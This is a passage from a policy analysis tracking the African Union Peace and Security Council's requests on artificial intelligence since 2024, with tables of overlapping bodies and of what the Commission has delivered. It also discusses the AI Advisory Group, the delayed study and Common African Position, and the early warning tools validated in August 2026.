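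The Assembly gave Abiy no list of tasks on AI. It was more specific about President Teodoro Obiang of Equatorial Guinea, whom it made the champion on humanitarian response at the same session. It set out what he should advocate, told the Commission to support him and asked for regular reports. The decision on Abiy requires progress reports only from Africa CDC, on health matters that include digital transformation.

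Ethiopia has still used its position. Its government organised a policy dialogue on AI with the Commission and the Institute for Security Studies in May 2025, according to the African Union's *Africa Declares AI a Strategic Priority as High-Level Dialogue Calls for Investment* (2025). Ethiopia's foreign minister chaired the Council's April 2026 meeting, where the head of the Ethiopian Artificial Intelligence Institute spoke and the ministers expressed support for Abiy's efforts. A champion this interested in AI could help connect the two processes, since he belongs to neither department.

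### Overlapping bodies and plans

The strategy, the Council and the Assembly have each produced proposals for much the same functions.

| Function | Strategy | Peace and Security Council | Assembly, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert advice | Expert group on peace and security; general advisory board | AI Advisory Group | Support for the existing panel on emerging technologies |
| Centre of excellence | Centre on AI safety and security | African AI centre, proposed in 2025 and again in 2026 | None |
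| Regular meeting | Annual conference on AI safety and security | African forum; annual conclave on global AI governance | Annual AI for Africa Conference |
| Plan of work | Five-year implementation plan | None | Roadmap for AI and digital public infrastructure |
| Common rules | Ethical principles and technical standards | African Charter on AI | AUDA-NEPAD's guidelines |

The expert group and the Advisory Group are the clearest duplicates. The strategy's expert group would assess how AI affects peace and security, and the Advisory Group does this too but also covers governance. Amani Africa argued in March 2025 that people should understand them as the same body. That reading is sensible, but neither the June 2024 nor the April 2026 communiqué confirms it.

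The idea probably came from the strategy's side first. Amani Africa traces it to the conceptual framework that the Executive Council endorsed in February 2024, four months before the Council asked for its group. Amani Africa may have confused the framework with the finished strategy, since its description of the framework closely resembles the strategy. Even if it did, the ICT ministers endorsed the strategy the same week the Council met, so their text must have been written before the communiqué.

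The plans for centres of excellence are less clear. Amani Africa records that in 2025 the Council wanted one for threat assessment and training, plus a Pan-African Academy for AI and a "Watch Center" to monitor AI developments. In April 2026 the ministers told the Commission to explore a centre for research, policy coordination, expertise and training that would also help bring AI into the AU's peace and security work. They did not mention the academy, the watch centre or the strategy's centre on AI safety. They assigned monitoring to the Commission and the Advisory Group instead.

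One centre could do all of this, and it need not be new. The strategy includes a request for the Commission to make an inventory of existing centres of excellence, research centres and think tanks, from which the AU could choose a host. Using an existing one would also be easier to reconcile with the moratorium on new AU bodies.

Dersso and Habu warn that the AU's many initiatives risk fragmenting its policy and call for one AU-wide governance framework. The table supports their warning, although AU bodies have coordinated more than it suggests. PAPS and AFRIPOL contributed to the strategy, Abou-Zeid briefed the Council's first AI session as infrastructure commissioner, and her department and PAPS jointly convened the Advisory Group's first meeting in March 2025.

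Contact at Council sessions seems to have weakened since then. Amani Africa expected Abou-Zeid's successor, Lerato Mataboge, to speak at the March 2025 session, but its later list of speakers does not include her. The April 2026 communiqué names no speaker from her department, although the ministers discussed start-ups, data and investment at that session.

A new AU-wide framework could take years and would add another document to the existing ones. The Council could remove much of the duplication sooner with a few sentences in its next AI communiqué confirming that the Advisory Group is the strategy's expert group and that the AU needs only one centre for AI safety and security.

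## What the Council asked the Commission to do and what has been delivered

Since June 2024 the Peace and Security Council has asked for about fifteen pieces of work on AI, and the Commission has clearly completed one of them, the AI Advisory Group. In April 2026 the Council was still asking the Commission to finish the two largest, a comprehensive study of AI and a Common African Position.

The status of the other requests is harder to establish because the Council rarely records that a task is complete. If it asks the Commission to speed up a task, the work was unfinished on that date. If it stops mentioning a request, the Commission may have delivered the work privately, the request may have lapsed, or the work may still be under way. For example, Amani Africa noted that the Council did not refer to the study at its March 2025 session, and the study was still unfinished 13 months later.

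| Request | Session | Responsible body | Latest known state | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Advisory Group | 1214 | PAPS, with Infrastructure and Energy | Delivered: at work since March 2025 | April 2026 |
| Comprehensive study | 1214, 1339 | Commission, with the Advisory Group | Unfinished | April 2026 |
| Common African Position on AI, peace, security, democracy and development | 1214, 1267, 1339 | Commission, with the Advisory Group | Unfinished | April 2026 |
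| Common African Position on humanitarian law and AI | 1214 | Special Rapporteur on International Law and Cyber Space | Unclear, probably unfinished | October 2025 |
| Frameworks for military AI | 1214 | Commission | Pending, then unclear | March 2025 |
| Options for continental governance | 1214 | PAPS, with Infrastructure and Energy | Pending, then unclear | March 2025 |
| Reports every six months | 1214 | PAPS and the Advisory Group | One briefing by the group's chair; written reports unclear | April 2026 |
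| African Charter on AI | 1267 | Commission | Council still calling for frameworks or a charter | April 2026 |
| AU Watch Center | 1267 | Commission | Council gave the monitoring to the Commission and the Advisory Group | April 2026 |
| African forum | 1267 | Commission | Still awaiting follow-up | April 2026 |
| Training programmes | 1267 | Commission | Still awaiting follow-up | April 2026 |
| AI tools in the CEWS | 1214, 1267, 1339 | Commission, with the RECs | Roadmap adopted; progress on related tools, but none described as AI | August 2026 |
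| African Fund for AI | 1267, 1339 | Commission | Not yet established | April 2026 |
| Centre of excellence | 1267, 1339 | Commission | Council asked the Commission to explore it | April 2026 |
| Periodic reports | 1339 | Commission, with the Advisory Group | Requested without a deadline | April 2026 |

The table leaves out several open-ended items from June 2024, such as using AI in "all peace processes" and strengthening cyber security. The Commission could always claim some progress on these, but nobody could show that it had finished them.

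### The Advisory Group

The Commission took just under nine months to set up the group. Amani Africa reports that PAPS issued the terms of reference in February 2025. The group first met on 6 March, two weeks before the Council's ministerial session on AI, and the ministers welcomed the group at that session.

*Peace Dividends* (2025), the African Union's PAPS newsletter, names five members, one for each region of Africa: Arielle Kitio Tsamo (Central), Kennedy Javuru (Eastern), Ahmed Abdel Fattah (Northern), Ntando Sipho Tembo (Southern) and Samson Itodo (Western). Itodo was chair by April 2026.

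Two Nigerian news reports, TheCable's *Samson Itodo appointed to AU advisory group on AI* and Trust Radio's *Samson Itodo Appointed to African Union Advisory Group on AI*, put the membership at nine. The four members other than the regional experts are probably institutions. According to Amani Africa, the regional experts were joined at the first meeting by PAPS, the Infrastructure and Energy department, the UN's technology office and the co-chair of NeTT4Peace, an AU network of think tanks. Together they make nine. The newsletter also lists a conflict resolution centre in Cairo among the participants. The centre may well share a seat with NeTT4Peace rather than be a tenth member, because its director was the network's co-chair in June 2024.

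Four of these people (Itodo, Javuru, the director of the Cairo centre and the UN's technology chief) spoke at the June 2024 session where the Council requested the group. Their earlier involvement probably made the group easier to assemble, but it also means the Council gets much of its expert advice from people it had already heard.

The African Union wants the group to assess how AI affects peace, security and governance, and to support the use of AI in peacebuilding, democratic processes, cyber security and early warning. The group should also advise on misinformation and on the ethical use of AI in military operations. Itodo's background is in law, public policy and elections, so he will need to rely on other members or on PAPS for help with military questions.

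The group's term is four years, ending around March 2029, and the Commission can renew it. The Council's secretariat does the group's administrative work, and TheCable reports that the group operates under Bankole Adeoye, the commissioner for PAPS. It is therefore closer to a panel of advisers inside the Commission than to an independent watchdog. Trust Radio describes its role in the study as "supporting" the Commission, which remains responsible for the result.

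According to Amani Africa, the group met in Nairobi in December 2025 to discuss its future plans, including the Common African Position. They also discussed the implications of AI trends for governance, conflict prevention and stability in Africa.

### The study and the Common African Position

In June 2024 the African Union Peace and Security Council asked for a study, "as soon as possible", of the impact of AI on peace, security, stability, democracy and development in Africa. The Council had already requested a similar study on emerging technologies and new media in August 2022. Amani Africa also lists that request among the relevant earlier decisions, which it described as still pending in March 2025.

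The Council requested the Common African Position three months before the UN Summit of the Future, with the summit in mind. At the same time, it called for a Global Compact on AI. The position was not ready in time for the summit, though African governments did have the broader African Digital Compact.

The ministers repeated the request in March 2025 and asked for regular updates. In December 2025 the Advisory Group was discussing how to develop the position. In March 2026 the Council told the group to include issues relating to women, so the text was still open to new subjects.

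In April 2026 the African Union Peace and Security Council asked the Commission to "expedite the finalization" of both the study and the position, and to submit them for its consideration. The group was still making plans for the position four months earlier, so the work may have been less advanced than "finalization" suggests.

The ministers also noted progress on a policy brief on AI for peace, security and governance, which the Council had not asked for in 2024. A brief could be a useful first step because the group could finish it sooner and test its main recommendations on governments before negotiating a common position. It would not replace the study, which the ministers requested separately in the same paragraph.

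The April communiqué is the latest clear evidence on both documents. The Commission may have finished one or both of them since then.

A common position would have been useful in November 2026, when the Council met its EU counterpart, the Political and Security Committee. The two bodies opened a joint retreat in Addis Ababa on 5 November, according to allAfrica (2026). AI governance was one of four subjects, alongside maritime security, terrorism, and women, peace and security. They held their annual consultative meeting the next day, according to the *Joint Communiqué* (2026) from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service.

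The allAfrica report, published while the talks were under way, mentions neither the study nor the common position. Both sides took the subject seriously enough to put it on the agenda, but that doesn't show that the African side had an agreed text. Without one, the Council's members could still draw on their own communiqués, which clearly call for a larger African role in global rules but are much vaguer about what those rules should be.

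### Humanitarian law, military AI and governance options

The Council set no date for the special rapporteur's position on humanitarian law, which can build on the AU's 2024 position on cyberspace.

The best available evidence of its progress is weak. Tana Forum's *Tana Outcome Report 2025* (2025) describes a side event at a security conference that October, where participants discussed the need for a common African position on military AI, along with safeguards and codes of conduct that uphold humanitarian law. This suggests that no finished position had been circulated. But participants may have meant the Commission's broader position, and people at conferences often call for things that officials are already drafting.

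The evidence on the military frameworks and the governance options is older. Amani Africa found no reference to either in the March 2025 communiqué and described the Council's earlier decisions as still pending. The Council did not ask about either in April 2026. The Commission may have internal drafts, but these are of little use to an army deciding now how to test a targeting system, because its officers would need access to them.

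### Reports to the Council

The Council asked for a report every six months but did not set a starting date. Three reports were due before the April 2026 session if the count began with the request in June 2024 (December 2024, June 2025 and December 2025), and two if it began with the Advisory Group's first meeting (September 2025 and March 2026).

Itodo's briefing to the ministers in April 2026 might count as the second of these, a month late. A year earlier, Youssouf had told them little except that the group had started work and held its first meeting. The Commission may also have sent the Council unpublished written reports, so the lack of public ones doesn't prove that it missed every date.

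In April 2026 the ministers asked for "periodic reports" on risks, opportunities and governance, with recommendations on regulation. This request is clearer than the 2024 one about what a report should contain, but it drops the six-month interval, so the Council can no longer hold the Commission to a deadline.

### The requests of March 2025

Amani Africa criticised the ministers for adding new requests in March 2025 without following up on the old ones. A year later, the ministers had not followed up on several of the new ones either. Just before the April 2026 session, Amani Africa named the Watch Center, the forum and the training programmes as decisions that the Council could follow up, but the ministers then mentioned none of them by name.

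The Watch Center was supposed to report regularly to governments, the RECs and the AU. In 2026, the ministers gave its monitoring work to the Commission and the Advisory Group. They asked for the work to "continue", so they seem to have believed it had already begun.

The forum was meant to bring partners together to share good practice on AI in peace and security. Other events have partly served this purpose, including the May 2025 dialogue in Addis Ababa and the first AI for Africa Conference, held in Cape Town that September. Amani Africa still treated the request for a forum as outstanding after both. AUDA-NEPAD's existing training in AI policy may also meet part of the Council's request on training, but the Council asked the Commission for broader programmes to train and retain African AI talent.

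The charter could take longest. The AU uses the word "charter" for some of its treaties, such as the African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance. If the AI charter is also a treaty, states would have to ratify it before it took effect. The Malabo Convention took nine years from adoption to entry into force. At that pace, a charter adopted in 2027 would bind its first states in 2036. The Council has not specified what kind of text it wants, and the phrase "frameworks/charter" in the 2026 communiqué leaves room for a quicker, non-binding text.

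### The fund and the centre of excellence

The African Fund for AI did not yet exist in April 2026, when the Council was still asking the Commission to "expedite the establishment" of it. The communiqué does not give the fund's size or name any contributors.

The Council asked the Commission only to "explore" the centre of excellence, so the Commission could meet the request with a paper on costs and possible hosts, even one that advised against a new centre. Both requests must be carried out "following due process", which probably means the Commission must first get the AU's usual approvals for new funding and new bodies.

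### AI in early warning

Apart from the Advisory Group, the most concrete result is the joint AI roadmap that the AU and the RECs adopted after a technical workshop in Kigali in November 2025 to review the whole CEWS. Amani Africa reports this but gives no steps or deadlines from the roadmap.

A joint plan makes sense because the RECs run their own warning systems. In *Advancing youth-led peacebuilding through digital technologies in Africa*, an October 2025 policy brief from the Institute for Security Studies, Liaga notes that the CEWS and the ECOWAS network increasingly use social media and reports from citizens, but that difficulty verifying reports and limited capacity to respond to them still hold such systems back.

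AI could worsen the verification problem before improving it. Suppose a team can check 50 reports a day and its current methods flag 60, so it checks 83 percent of them. If a new AI tool scans far more sources and flags 600 a day, the same team checks 8 percent. The tool would help only if it also ranked the reports well, or if the AU hired more people to check them.

The Council returned to early warning on 24 August 2026, at its 1364th meeting. The African Union Peace and Security Council (2026), in its communiqué from that meeting, validated three things:

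- a prototype of a tool for assessing threats and mapping risks across the continent;
- a "Trigger Model", which links warnings to early responses, subject to amendments from the Council's members;
- a prototype warning system on governance from the African Peer Review Mechanism, through which African states review one another's governance.

The communiqué mentions neither AI nor the Kigali roadmap, so it is not evidence that the AU has carried out the roadmap. The meeting still advanced some of the groundwork. The mapping tool is an obvious place to add the AI the Council wanted in April. The Council also told the Commission to connect the new tools to the CEWS and the regional systems, which would give any later AI system more data.

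None of this was ready for use in August. The Council asked to see the finished mapping tool before its launch, and the Commission still had to complete a protocol for putting the Trigger Model into practice. The model is probably the AU's response to the Assembly's request for early-action guidelines by June 2026, or at least closely related to it.

Much of the communiqué is meant to reassure governments. The Council stressed that the tools were not an "external monitoring or punitive instrument", and it wanted continuous consultation with member states and a contact point in each. Consultation can catch false alarms, because a government may know that the troop movement in a satellite image is a parade. It also lets a government try to get a correct warning dismissed, which is a serious weakness when that government is causing the danger. The Council also asked for "independence of analysis",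 but did not explain whose judgment would prevail if a state and the analysts disagreed.

### Why the work is late

The Council did not explain the delay when it asked again for the study and the common position in April 2026. Outside researchers have criticised how the Commission works in general, but they were not writing about these two documents.

The Institute for Security Studies' *PSC Report* (2025) argues that in PAPS, the department created by the merger, crisis response overshadows conflict prevention and policy foresight. Liaga recommends better coordination between the Commission's security and technology divisions on AI and digital peace projects. The focus on crises or poor coordination could slow a long study that needs both departments. In August 2026, the Council appealed to member states for funds, staff and technical help for the early warning tools, not for the study.

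The AU's work on climate and security suggests that the AI documents are not unusually late. The Council requested a study on climate and security in May 2018 and returned to it at six later sessions listed by Amani Africa. The study was still unfinished at the last of these, in March 2025, and by then the Council wanted the Commission to take account of contributions from all member states, the RECs and Africa's climate negotiators. *Advancing the Common African Position on Climate Change, Peace and Security*, from the German development agency GIZ, describes a later workshop with member states in Nairobi and a roadmap for finishing the related common position before the COP31 climate summit.

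A delay that long would do more damage to a study of AI than to one of climate change. A study that took seven years from June 2024 would appear in 2031, after the Continental AI Strategy had ended, and its early chapters would describe systems no longer in use. Short reports, each marked with its date, suit the subject better than one comprehensive study, if the Council restores a deadline for them.
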